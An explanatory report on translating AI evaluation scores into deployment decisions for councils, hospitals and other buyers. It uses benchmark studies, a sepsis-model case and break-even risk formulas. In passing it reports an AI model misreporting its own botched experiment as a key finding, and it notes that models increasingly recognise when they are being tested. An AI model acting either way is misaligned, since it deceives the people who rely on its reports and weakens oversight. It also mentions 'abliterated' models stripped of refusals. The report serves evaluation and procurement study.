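# Translating AI capability and safety evaluations into decisions for non-technical deployers

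## What deployers must decide and what evaluations report

In an AI evaluation, someone gives an AI system a set of questions or tasks, marks its responses and reports the result, usually as a number. Engineers use these tests to learn whether one version of a system is better than another. Hospitals, councils, banks and schools see the same numbers in sales documents when deciding whether to buy a system, and the people making that decision are rarely engineers.

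A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or services, usually without having built it. Translation is any step that turns an evaluation result into something a deployer can act on, such as a risk estimate, a grade, a certificate or a paragraph of advice. Translation can drop a detail that would have changed the decision, or make the result look more precise than the test was.

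### The parties and their decisions

The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The evaluator runs the test and scores the answers, and may be the provider, an outside laboratory or the deployer. The people affected by the system may be patients, tenants, borrowers or pupils. Provider and deployer are also legal terms. The European Union's AI Act, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a deployer as any person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. Under this definition, a village school with a chatbot subscription is a deployer.

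The provider's role is often split between two companies, one that builds the model and one that sells a product based on it. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, interviewed nine people from firms that sell AI to American public bodies and ten from such bodies. Many of the firms build on a larger company's model, and they often could not answer questions about its training data because they had no access to the information.

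Besides whether to buy a system, a deployer must decide which tasks it may do, what checks a person makes on its output, and what would make the organisation stop using it. A council could let a chatbot give out office opening hours but not answer questions about eligibility. The AI Act will place similar duties on deployers of high-risk systems, its category for uses with serious consequences for safety or rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, and monitor how the system runs. A deployer with reason to think the system presents a risk must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. The article doesn't give a failure rate that would count as such a reason, so the deployer has to work one out.

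The value of a human check depends on the staff who perform it. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) distinguishes between an organisation's choice to deploy a tool, an employee's choice to consult it, and reliance, which is how often employees replace their own first decision with the tool's output. An employee who accepts nearly every output adds little protection, and testing the system alone doesn't show whether employees do this.

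Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, asked 19 employees of seven American cities how purchases run in practice. In a full competitive purchase, the city publishes its requirements, providers send proposals, and a panel scores them. One procurement specialist showed the researchers an example in which a panel of ten colleagues gave marks from 1 to 15 under headings such as the project team's qualifications and the project plan. The panel then picked three providers for a live demonstration. Cities had to sign a contract before they could use a system behind a provider's paywall, so they could test such a system themselves only after signing. Cheap and free tools often went through none of these steps, because staff could get them with a city purchasing card or without paying.

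IT departments reviewed matters such as security, ease of use and fit with existing software. They did not usually check whether the product works as described, since buyers of ordinary software tend to assume it does. One interviewee's team bought a chatbot service without raising the risk of false answers with the provider. Three of the seven cities had changed their procedures for AI, and some cities now ask providers how they tested a system and how it performed.

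### What a test measures

A capability evaluation tests what a system can do. For a chatbot that handles benefit enquiries, one test question might be, "I get help with my rent and my partner has just moved in. Do I have to tell you?" The evaluator compares the chatbot's reply with the correct answer, which is that the claimant must report the change promptly.

A safety evaluation tests how often, or under what conditions, a system behaves harmfully. An item on the same subject might read: "My partner has moved in and I can't afford to lose the money. How do I fill in the form so nobody notices?" The system fails if it coaches the resident in hiding the partner, and passes if it declines and explains what help the rules allow. The two kinds of test overlap. If the chatbot wrongly tells the first resident that there is no need to report the partner, that is a capability failure that may also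 leave someone in debt to the council.

The score summarizes many such marks, and its meaning depends on the questions and the marking rule. Kuehnert and colleagues came across a provider that claimed 90% accuracy from "internal testing". A buyer can't tell from that claim what the questions were or what counted as accurate.

The choice of summary matters as well. van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build products on top of language models. One, a data scientist in content moderation, reported results as an F1 score because colleagues could follow a single number even if they did not know what F1 was. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged posts that really break the rules) with recall (the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flags):

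F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A system with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 has an F1 score of 0.72, and so does one with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.9. The first misses four in ten bad posts, while four in ten of the posts flagged by the second are acceptable. A manager who sees only the 0.72 cannot tell which system the organisation is about to buy, or whether that score is good enough. Van der Maden and colleagues call the standard for "good enough" a criterion and separate it from the measurement, because somebody has to choose it.

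They also distinguish tests of a model from tests of a product. A product adds its own instructions, a document search and a screen layout to the model, and any of these can cause or prevent an error. A model's published score is therefore weak evidence about a chatbot that a smaller firm has built with that model.

Three more terms help deployers get from scores to decisions. A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a chatbot that wrongly tells residents they do not qualify for a benefit. Harm is what happens to a person as a result, such as a family not claiming the benefit and falling behind with the rent. Risk combines how likely a harm is in a given use with how bad it would be, and the AI Act defines it in nearly the same way. A test of the chatbot measures how often the hazard appears in its answers to the test questions. It does not measure how often residents ask such questions,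 whether they act on the answers or how much a mistake would harm them.

The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, which the provider specifies in its instructions, technical documents and sales material. A council that wants to use the system for something else has no performance figure, in the Act's sense, for that use.

### From result to decision: the benefits chatbot

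In an invented example, a council is considering a chatbot that answers residents' questions about benefits. The council tests it on 600 questions, and an automated judge, which is another AI model that marks the answers, labels 12 of the answers (2.0%) seriously wrong. The service receives 40,000 enquiries a month.

| Step | In the benefits chatbot | Format in which people pass it on |
|---|---|---|
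| Test result | The automated judge marked 12 of 600 answers seriously wrong | A percentage, sometimes with the number of questions |
| Claim about the system | "The chatbot rarely makes serious mistakes about benefits" | A sentence in a sales document, a grade, a certificate |
| Risk in this use | How many residents a month act on a seriously wrong answer, and what they lose | A number, a range, a colour in a risk register |
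| Decision | Launch for all enquiries, launch with an officer checking answers about eligibility, or do not launch | Contract terms, instructions to staff, a rule for stopping |

Each row needs information that the row above does not contain. To get from the result to the claim, the council has to know whether the 600 questions resemble what residents ask, and whether the automated judge marks answers as an experienced benefits officer would. To get from the claim to the risk, it has to know that there are 40,000 enquiries, roughly how many concern money that a household depends on, and roughly how often residents double-check the answers. The decision then depends on what service residents would otherwise get. A chatbot that makes some serious errors might still leave them better off if they now wait forty minutes on the telephone and many give up, but probably not if trained officers answer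 within a minute.

No single party has all of this information. The evaluator knows how the test worked, the council knows its own traffic, and the residents know best how a wrong answer would affect them. They usually share information in one of the formats in the right-hand column, and the details that get passed on depend on the format. For example, people can repeat the "2.0%" figure widely without mentioning the 600 questions or the automated judge.

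British councils are in a similar position. *AI in local government* (2026) reports that councils' use of AI is increasing and that many councils consider themselves at a fairly early stage. TransportXtra's *AI experts call for national guidance on local authority procurement* describes a knowledge gap between councils and industry that makes suppliers' claims hard for buyers to assess. The Local Government Association, the councils' national body, issued a tender notice, *AI Evaluation Toolkit for Local Authorities* (2025), seeking a supplier to help officers design and run their own evaluations. In March 2026 the trade body techUK held a workshop for buyers and providers on how to tell meaningful evidence from marketing language.

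### How people use scores

Early evidence on what people do with evaluation results comes from an interview study about benchmarks, the shared tests on which developers compare their models. For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024. All had used benchmarks in their work or had decided against using them. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. Most had technical jobs: doctoral students, professors, software developers, a chief technology officer. Only a nurse, a senior policy manager and a venture capitalist had titles that suggest non-technical jobs, and no procurement officer is listed. The group was far better equipped to interpret a score than the average deployer.

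All of them used benchmarks to compare one model with another, and low scores carried more weight than high ones in these comparisons. When scores dropped, product teams looked for the fault, and a research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. One developer of benchmarks for safety-related features became nervous when colleagues wanted to launch a product based on a benchmark. A software developer had never seen anyone launch a product, or hold one back, because of a benchmark. This seems to conflict with the research engineer's account, but the engineer worked in research, while the software developer worked on products, where teams had other evidence to go on.

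Product and policy staff wanted to know how good a system is in absolute terms, which a ranking does not show. An AI engineer gave the example of a test of legal work on which every model scores between 70 and 80%. Should a firm rely on the models now, or wait for 95 or 99%? And what if human lawyers score 60%? The council with the benefits chatbot has the same problem. If a rival product gave 24 seriously wrong answers to the same 600 questions, the council would have some reason to prefer its own candidate, which gave 12, but it still would not know whether 12 is few enough.

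Koyejo, one of the study's co-authors, later named the two uses in *Compass and certificate*. A score used to show direction is a compass, and a score used to show readiness is a certificate. The essay cites a 2019 experiment in which researchers wrote new test sets for well-known image-recognition benchmarks. On ImageNet, the best known, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in almost the same order. Koyejo does not treat that as a general law, since developers who train towards a particular test can change the order too. A developer who misreads a compass loses some training time, whereas a false certificate harms users who had no part in the measurement. A product team can protect itself by running a pilot before it commits. The cities in Johnson and colleagues' study often could not do this because the contract came first.

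Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on self-reports and that few of their interviewees had rejected benchmarks outright. The models of 2024 are also long out of date, but this matters less because the finding concerns the kind of information a decision needs, which newer models do not change.

Later studies involve people closer to the buyer. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed product builders, many of whom supply deployers, between February and May 2025. Some looked at public leaderboards to narrow their choice of model. None ran a full set of standard benchmarks on a finished product, and one called such tests "bordering on useless" for evaluating one. They relied on informal trials, users' complaints and expert opinion. A designer of municipal services, who does work similar to building the benefits chatbot, was still evaluating case by case and hoping that patterns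 would emerge.

Public-sector buyers told Kuehnert and colleagues that they wanted enough evidence to judge for themselves what was good enough, although one finance specialist had no interest in the technology and asked only how it would solve the problem. Buyers often had no score to interpret, because 21 of the 39 provider disclosures the researchers examined contained no performance results. Agencies relied instead on general certificates for security and organisational practice, which do not cover how a model behaves.

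The only large-scale data on whether deployers check their models come from hospitals. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) analysed 2024 survey responses from 2,174 hospitals. Among those with predictive models, which estimate such things as a patient's chance of readmission, 65.6% had checked most or all of the models for accuracy on their own data, 52.9% had checked most or all for bias, and 53.3% monitored most or all after introducing them. Checking for accuracy seems to be becoming more common. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* found that among hospitals with machine learning, the share that evaluated all or most models for accuracy rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024.

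These surveys count checks but don't record whether hospitals acted on the results. Predictive models are easier to check than chatbots, because a prediction that a patient will return to hospital, for example, can be compared with what happened, while somebody has to judge whether a chatbot's answer was right. Even so, 32.6% of the hospitals with predictive models did none of the three checks for most of those models. Of that group, 28.2% were already using generative AI inside their patient record systems.

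## What a test score supports beyond the test

A deployer that adopts a system without checking it locally is assuming that someone else's test still applies in its own setting. Even a deployer that runs its own test, as the council did with the benefits chatbot, has to go beyond the result. To get from 12 seriously wrong answers out of 600 to a view of the service, the council has to infer some or all of the following:

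- The chatbot would do about as well on other questions of the same kind as it did on these 600.
- The marks reflect the quality they are named after, in this case the correctness of advice about benefits.
- If the provider tested only the underlying model, the finished product behaves like that model.
- Residents who are in a hurry, and who act on what they read, get answers as good as the testers got.

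Any one of these can be false while the others are true, so good evidence for one is no help with the rest.

### From the sampled questions to the rest

The way testers choose their questions can matter more than the small differences chance creates between any sample and the whole, or the mistakes an automated judge makes. If benefits officers wrote the 600 questions, they probably used full sentences and asked about one rule at a time, whereas residents describe a partner, a second job and a missed letter in the same question.

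HarmEval is a collection of harmful requests for testing chatbots. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reports that HarmEval's developers filtered the requests with an older program for detecting toxic language, which favoured requests in abusive wording. A fraudster's polite request for help with a letter to pensioners would probably have been left out. A low failure rate on HarmEval is therefore weak evidence of how a chatbot responds to polite fraudsters.

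Test results can change even when a new sample is carefully chosen to resemble the original, as happened when researchers built a new test set for ImageNet. Language models may also have seen published test questions and their answers during training, because they learn from much of the public internet.

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 test only for risks their developers had defined in advance. In 166, the main or only result is the share of responses that pass or fail. Some developers call that share the "probability" of unsafe behaviour. Yu and colleagues prefer to call it an observed frequency and keep "probability" for estimates that account for uncertainty, changing conditions and failures that tend to occur together.

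The word changes what a buyer thinks the number measures. The council's 2.0% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the chatbot fails on another question written by the same officers, but not of the chance that it fails the next resident, because the questions did not come from residents' enquiries.

Yu and colleagues illustrate the difference with Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024. It failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 4.9% of those involving hateful content. They multiplied each failure rate by how often such requests appeared in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. This gave about 1 and 7 failures per 100,000 messages, which raised the ratio between the two categories from roughly two to one to roughly six to one. The calculation accounts for how common each type of request is but not for how people word it, so it still assumes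 that the model fails as often on real requests as on test requests in the same category.

### From the test to the quality in its name

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. It differs from reliability, which is whether repeating the test gives the same result. Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), in *The black box of AI assessment*, explain the difference with a spelling test of ten words. Different markers would agree on a pupil's score, so the test is reliable. It may also be an adequate measure of spelling, but it has poor construct validity as a measure of writing because the score is weak evidence of how well the pupil writes.

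A test can be reliable and measure what it claims to measure, yet still be irrelevant to a given use. For example, a test of advice about American food assistance could be of almost no use to a British council.

Construct validity is harder to establish for safety than for spelling, because people disagree about what counts as an unsafe answer. To measure how much this matters, Khan and Hadfield-Menell took five safety benchmarks, all of which derive their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies. They split each benchmark into its set of requests and its scorer, which is an automated judge with its instructions and its rule for what fails. Thirteen open models answered every request once, and all five scorers then marked the same answers. This gave 25 combinations of request sets and scorers, only five of which were benchmarks as their developers had released them.

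The requests from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, produced these results:

| Scorer taken from | What the scorer looks for in an unsafe answer | Answers marked unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any degree of answer to the request | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | No refusal, and specific, convincing content | about 45% |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | A high degree of compliance with a request that breaks policy | about 29% |
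| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | about 12% |

The models' answers are identical in every row. A buyer shown the top figure would probably reject all of these models, while a buyer shown the bottom one might see a problem that a few safeguards could handle. A school that wants its homework assistant to avoid certain subjects may need a scoring rule that counts any answer on them as a failure, while a public library may need one that counts only usable instructions. But the ForbiddenQuestions scorer also gave nearly every model a failing mark on other benchmarks' requests, so its scores barely distinguished safer models from less safe ones.

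Across the whole experiment, changing the scorer affected the results more than changing the requests did. The typical spread (standard deviation) was about 16 percentage points for scorers and 10 for requests. This comparison is less certain than the results in the table because the pattern held for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call it suggestive.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell also checked whether different benchmarks rank models similarly on the same kind of harm. Two benchmarks that both measure how well models protect privacy should produce similar privacy rankings, and those rankings should be more alike than a single benchmark's rankings for privacy and malware. They compared rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. For fraud, the correlation between benchmarks was 0.84, slightly above the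 0.81 between fraud and other harms within the same benchmark. For privacy, the correlation was only 0.29 between benchmarks, compared with 0.69 between privacy and other harms within the same benchmark. A model's place in a privacy ranking therefore depended more on which benchmark was used than on how well the model protected privacy. The same pattern appeared for political campaigning and for a category covering hate, harassment and violence.

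Many of the disputed answers were responses to borderline requests, such as how someone could use a data breach to obtain private information. Some scorers penalised any substantial explanation, while others penalised only step-by-step help. A bank that reads "scores well on privacy" in a sales document would need to know which standard the scorer used.

Only four of the ten categories passed the test, all by small margins, and the researchers matched categories by their labels, so two sets of "privacy" requests may cover different things. These limits weaken the study as evidence about any one benchmark, but the buyer, who also has only the label to go on, faces the same problem. Current models would produce different percentages from the small ones tested, but the rules in the table would still differ on what counts as an unsafe answer.

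### From a general index to a particular job

A similar problem arises when a buyer treats a general capability score as a measure of fitness for one kind of work. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out, it led the index with 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra set a record on the mathematics benchmarks but trailed Fable on software engineering by 164 to 167. A firm that wanted help with code would have had reason to pick Fable, despite its lower overall score.

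*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) compared six models on Epoch's own work in November. Fable and Astra scored almost the same on the index, but when their work was graded by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees, Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%. None of the six models met that standard on any task, although two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempts.

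The previous round, from October, shows the design most clearly. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas, among them graphic design, short research reports and experiment planning. Each model received roughly what a new employee would get, including a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), an average score of 65% means that the output met 65% of the points on which Epoch would judge an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye still count this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work if a person had submitted it. The points a model misses may also be the hard ones. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models, it set their computation limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It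 then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models.

In that October round, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% on the checklists, although the index by then had Astra ahead by 169 to 166. In the next round, their checklist scores differed but their index scores did not. Index points and checklist percentages are different units, and a three-point gap on the index may be small. Even so, a deployer could not have predicted either result from the index.

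There are good reasons not to rely on the 17 points. The average covers 11 equally weighted tasks, so two tasks going from no marks to full marks would move it by 18 points, and a single attempt at each task leaves plenty of room for luck. Epoch is also an unusual employer, because its staff write about AI for a living. It removes tasks once a model can do them, which is partly why the remaining tasks are ones that models fail. For example, it dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. For someone deciding what to deploy, that dropped task may be the most useful result in the exercise, since Epoch now partly automates that step.

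The comparison is good evidence that two models can score the same on an index and perform very differently on a particular job, but weak evidence that Fable 5.2 would beat Astra by a similar margin in a council's benefits office.

Benchmarks built from paid work partly close this gap. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three of them in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and expect progress on them to go along with real usefulness. But the benchmark tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained, while much office work consists of finding out what the task is, so even high scores would not imply that AI can do a whole job from start to finish.

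### From the model to the product

A company that builds a product on a model sometimes changes the model itself, as well as adding its own instructions and document search. Khan and Hadfield-Menell's 13 models included three "abliterated" ones, which are open models that somebody has altered to stop refusing requests. Two of these, made from Llama and Qwen models, ranked among the four least safe under every combination of requests and scorers that could separate the models. A buyer of a product built on one of them who looked up the safety score of the original Llama or Qwen model would find a score for a different system from the one in the product.

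Reputable suppliers are unlikely to sell a hospital an abliterated model, but they may well sell models with extra training in medicine or finance. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that the safety rankings of these specialized models varied most. One finance model moved across nine of the 13 places depending on the requests and the scorer, and a medical model and a second finance model each moved across six. Even a test of the right specialized model can therefore leave it unclear how safe that model is compared with others.

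A product can also fail even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose the benefits chatbot looks up the council's documents before it answers, and the search returns last year's rates. A model with an excellent score for reading comprehension will then accurately copy the wrong amount. Conversely, a product that answers only questions about opening hours may be harmless even though its model gives poor advice on eligibility.

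### From test conditions to real use

Testers control who asks the questions and when, and nobody in a test has to act on the answer. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use. The best-documented failure of inferring real-world performance from test results, though, involves an older and much simpler kind of system.

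Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment matters a great deal. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, used data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems to build a model that regularly calculated each inpatient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals came to use it. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

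Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model would have flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843, or about one in eight, involved sepsis. It would have missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, 67% of the total.

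Clinicians had already given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843, so the hospital would have had to investigate about 38 flagged patients for each one whose treatment an alert might have sped up. An AUC cannot show this because it contains no information about what the staff already know.

Epic objected that hospitals need to tune the threshold before they use the model. Tuning changes the number of alerts, but only by trading false alarms against missed cases. The AUC summarises performance over all thresholds, so tuning could not have raised it above 0.63.

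Part of the gap between the two results is probably a problem of construct validity. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals assign for payment, whereas the Michigan team used clinical criteria. The model also used doctors' antibiotic orders as an input. When a doctor who already suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the risk score rises, and the model is credited with a prediction the doctor has in effect already made.

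Epic revised the model in 2022. The health news site STAT reported that the company had adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) later re-examined the original version at Michigan in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. The model did about as well as chance when they counted only predictions made before doctors ordered a blood culture, which is an early sign that doctors suspect infection.

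Tarabichi and colleagues (2022), writing in *Critical Care Medicine*, randomly assigned emergency patients at the MetroHealth hospital system in Cleveland to usual care or to care in which doctors and pharmacists received alerts from Epic's model. The typical wait for antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours without. The setting differed from Michigan's, and a pharmacist was ready to act on each alert. A mediocre predictor can evidently be useful when staff have the time and a procedure for responding. MetroHealth could not have learned from Epic's figure or Michigan's whether that was true of its own emergency department.

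### Scoring the benchmarks themselves

Few buyers could investigate a benchmark as the Michigan team investigated the sepsis model. BenchRisk is an attempt to do some of that work for them. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu et al., 2025) reviews the documentation of 26 benchmarks and lists 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone who relies on it for a decision, along with 196 precautions against these failures. The failures fall under five headings: whether the benchmark covers enough, whether people can understand its results, whether it is consistent, whether it is correct, and how long it stays valid.

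Each failure has a severity between 0 and 1 and starts with a likelihood of 1, on the pessimistic assumption that it will happen unless somebody prevents it. Each precaution then removes a fraction of the likelihood or the severity, and the benchmark earns points for the risk removed:

points = starting severity × 1 − remaining severity × remaining likelihood

Developers can tune their systems to a benchmark if they can run it as often as they like. This failure has a severity of 0.8. AILuminate, a safety benchmark, restricts such runs, which cuts the likelihood of the failure from 1 to 0.3. The risk, severity times likelihood, therefore falls from 0.8 to 0.24, and AILuminate gets the difference, 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, has no such restriction and gets no points.

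A test can also fail when a developer builds its marking tool or answers into the system being tested. WinoGrande is slightly less vulnerable to this than AILuminate because it uses a fixed list of correct answers, which an honest developer would have no reason to include in a product. AILuminate relies on keeping its marking tool private.

A high BenchRisk score means that a benchmark is less likely to mislead its user. It doesn't show whether models that do well on the benchmark are safe. All 26 benchmarks scored had a significant risk of misleading users in at least one category.

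The decimals come from expert judgement, not from counts of misled buyers. Five of the researchers separately scored one benchmark, a test of social bias, and all agreed on 117 of the 196 precautions, which is moderate agreement by the usual statistical measure. McGregor and colleagues also worked from public documents, so a benchmark gets no credit for a precaution its developers take but don't mention. The list of failures is probably more useful to a deployer than the totals, because a procurement officer who doesn't know what 0.56 means can still ask a provider whether it could practise on the test.

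### When an imperfect score is enough

A deployer often needs to know only whether to reject a system, or which of two to prefer. Under some conditions, a flawed score is good enough for both decisions.

A bad result can rule a system out when the test is no harder than the job and the deployer accepts the test's scoring rule. If the benefits chatbot gives wrong answers to clear questions from officers, the council has little reason to expect it to do better with confused ones from residents. Likewise, Epoch's results were enough to rule out leaving any of the models unsupervised on its remaining tasks. A bad result from the ForbiddenQuestions scorer would not be enough to rule a system out, because almost every model gets one. Nor does a low score on eligibility questions rule out a chatbot that will only give opening hours. Good results are less decisive than bad ones, because a system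 that passes one test can still fail in ways the test does not cover.

Ranking works when the gap is wide and the order stays the same across benchmarks. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's experiment, Gemma-2-9B-IT ranked among the three safest models under every combination that could separate the models, and the two abliterated models stayed near the bottom. A deployer choosing between Gemma and either of those could have used any of these combinations. The models in the middle changed places much more, and the respectable products on a deployer's shortlist are likely to resemble them. If two reasonable benchmarks rank the candidates in opposite orders, the deployer should treat the candidates as tied and use another basis for the decision, preferably a trial with its own enquiries if the seller allows one before purchase.

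The candidates also need to answer the same questions and be scored by the same judge, and even then one product may score higher because of its tone. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite an experiment in which starting an answer with an apology shifted automated judges' preferences by up to 98%. If the judge marked 12 answers from the council's candidate and 24 from its rival as seriously wrong, an officer could read all 36 in an afternoon, along with a few dozen that the judge had passed, and check whether the rival gave worse advice or only lost marks for its tone.

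## From a failure rate to a risk estimate and a decision

Suppose the officers read the chatbot's 12 bad answers and agree with the automated judge about all of them. The council then has a failure rate of 2.0%, but it still doesn't know whether that is low enough to launch. To find out, it has to estimate how much harm the failures would do and compare that with what the chatbot would save.

### A simple risk model

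The simplest useful estimate multiplies four numbers:

expected monthly loss = failure rate × exposure × share of failures not caught × loss from each uncaught failure

Exposure is how often the deployed system is used in situations where it could cause the harm. The benefits chatbot's exposure is 40,000 enquiries a month, so a failure rate of 2.0% gives 800 seriously wrong answers a month before any checking, provided that real enquiries are about as hard as the test questions.

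Some of the 800 errors will do no damage, because the resident notices something odd or rings the council before acting. Suppose, again using invented figures, that residents and staff catch 60% in time and that each remaining error costs £200 on average, including the money the household misses out on and the staff time needed to fix it. Each month, that leaves 320 uncaught errors and an expected loss of £64,000.

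To estimate the share of errors caught, the council could phone a sample of residents during a trial and ask what they did next. Old complaint files would give some idea of the loss. Both are worth the effort, because the expected loss doubles to £128,000 if residents and staff catch only 20% of the errors, even if the chatbot stays the same. Exposure can also rise after launch, because a service that answers at midnight attracts questions people wouldn't have phoned to ask.

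### The break-even failure rate

Let b be what the council saves on each enquiry the chatbot handles, and let L be the average loss from a serious error, averaged over the errors that somebody catches and those that nobody does. In the example, L is 40% of £200, or £80. If p is the failure rate, the average gain from each enquiry is

b − p × L

This is positive when

p < b / L

The fraction b/L is the decision threshold, the failure rate at which the deployer's best choice changes. If the chatbot saves £2 an enquiry, the council's threshold is 2/80, or 2.5%. A chatbot with a failure rate of 2.0% is below the threshold. It saves £80,000 a month and causes £64,000 of losses, for a net gain of £16,000.

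A medicines helpline might test a similar chatbot on its own questions and also get a failure rate of 2.0%. It too would save £2 an enquiry, but wrong advice about a dose costs £400 on average, so its threshold is 0.5%. At 2.0%, it would lose an average of £8 on each enquiry to save £2, and a provider that described this as "a low error rate" would be misleading the helpline. On these figures, the council should launch its chatbot and the helpline should not, although their test scores are identical.

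Fixed costs lower the threshold a little. A licence fee of £10,000 a month works out at 25p an enquiry, which cuts the council's net saving to £1.75 and its threshold to about 2.2%.

If the council has only a vague idea of L, it can instead calculate b/p, the loss at which a chatbot with this failure rate breaks even. With b at £2 and p at 2.0%, that loss is £100. Officers who cannot agree whether a serious error costs £70 or £90 may still agree that it costs less than £100, which is enough to make the decision.

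The formula also works for parts of a service. Of the 600 test questions, let 150 be about eligibility, and let 11 of the 12 serious errors be among them. The failure rate is then 7.3% for eligibility and 0.2% for everything else. If a quarter of real enquiries are about eligibility too, the council's options look like this:

| Option | Monthly gain |
|---|---|
| Do not launch | £0 |
| Launch for all enquiries without checks | £16,000 |
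| Launch for everything except eligibility | £54,700 |
| Launch for all enquiries; officers check eligibility answers and catch 90% of the errors | £58,800 |
| The same, but officers catch only 50% of the errors | £35,300 |

The checks cost £1 an answer, or about three minutes of an officer's time. They are better than leaving eligibility out only if officers catch at least 83% of the errors. The council can test this by adding some known wrong answers to the queue. Launching for all enquiries without checks is the worst of the launch options, although it looked acceptable when the only alternative was not launching.

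### Losses the average hides

The b/L rule counts every pound equally, whoever gains or loses it. The council gets the savings from the chatbot, but residents bear most of the losses. If £10 of each £80 loss is staff time and the other £70 is money residents miss out on, the £16,000 net gain is made up of a £72,000 gain for the council and a £56,000 loss for residents.

A council that looked only at its own budget would use an L of £10, which gives a threshold of 20%. At that failure rate the chatbot would give 8,000 seriously wrong answers a month and cost residents £560,000. This could happen without anyone at the council being callous, because the accounts show the savings but not the benefits that residents never claimed.

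Losing £70 also hurts a household on benefits more than it hurts a council. If the council counts each pound that residents lose as two, L rises to £150 and the threshold falls to 1.3%, so the chatbot does not meet it. How much weight to give residents' losses is a political choice, and councillors are better placed to make it than whoever ran the test.

Rare, very large losses can also change the answer. If one serious error in 1,000 leads to an eviction that costs £100,000 in all, this adds £100 to L. The threshold drops from 2.5% to 1.1%, and the chatbot fails again. With 800 serious errors a month, the council should expect nine or ten such evictions a year. A test with only 12 errors was very unlikely to reveal this, and there is a 45% chance that a month's trial would include no evictions.

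Errors can also occur together. When a document contains last year's rates, every resident who asks about them gets the same wrong answer until somebody corrects the document, whereas a confused officer misinforms only the people they deal with. The average loss stays the same, but the worst month is much worse, and the council needs enough staff to handle it.

For some harms, a deployer may refuse to name a price and instead set a maximum acceptable rate. The American aviation regulator, for example, requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*). Savings on fuel or tickets don't raise that limit. A medicines helpline could set a limit for fatal advice and still use b/L for errors that only waste a caller's time.

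So far the comparison has been with a service that makes no serious errors, which is unfair to the chatbot if officers make them too. If officers give seriously wrong answers at a rate h, and these do as much damage as the chatbot's, deployment pays when

p < h + b / L

With h at 1%, the council's threshold rises from 2.5% to 3.5%. The comparison is easy to rig, though, because officers will make more mistakes answering from memory than with the guidance open, and a provider will prefer the higher error rate. The council should give its officers the same 600 questions under normal working conditions, mix their answers with the chatbot's, and have someone mark them without knowing which answers are the chatbot's. The comparison should also cover residents who currently give up trying to get an answer by telephone.

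### Tools that flag cases

Many systems that deployers buy flag cases for a person to act on, such as patients who may be developing sepsis or payments that may be fraudulent. These tools make two kinds of error with different consequences, so a single failure rate is not enough.

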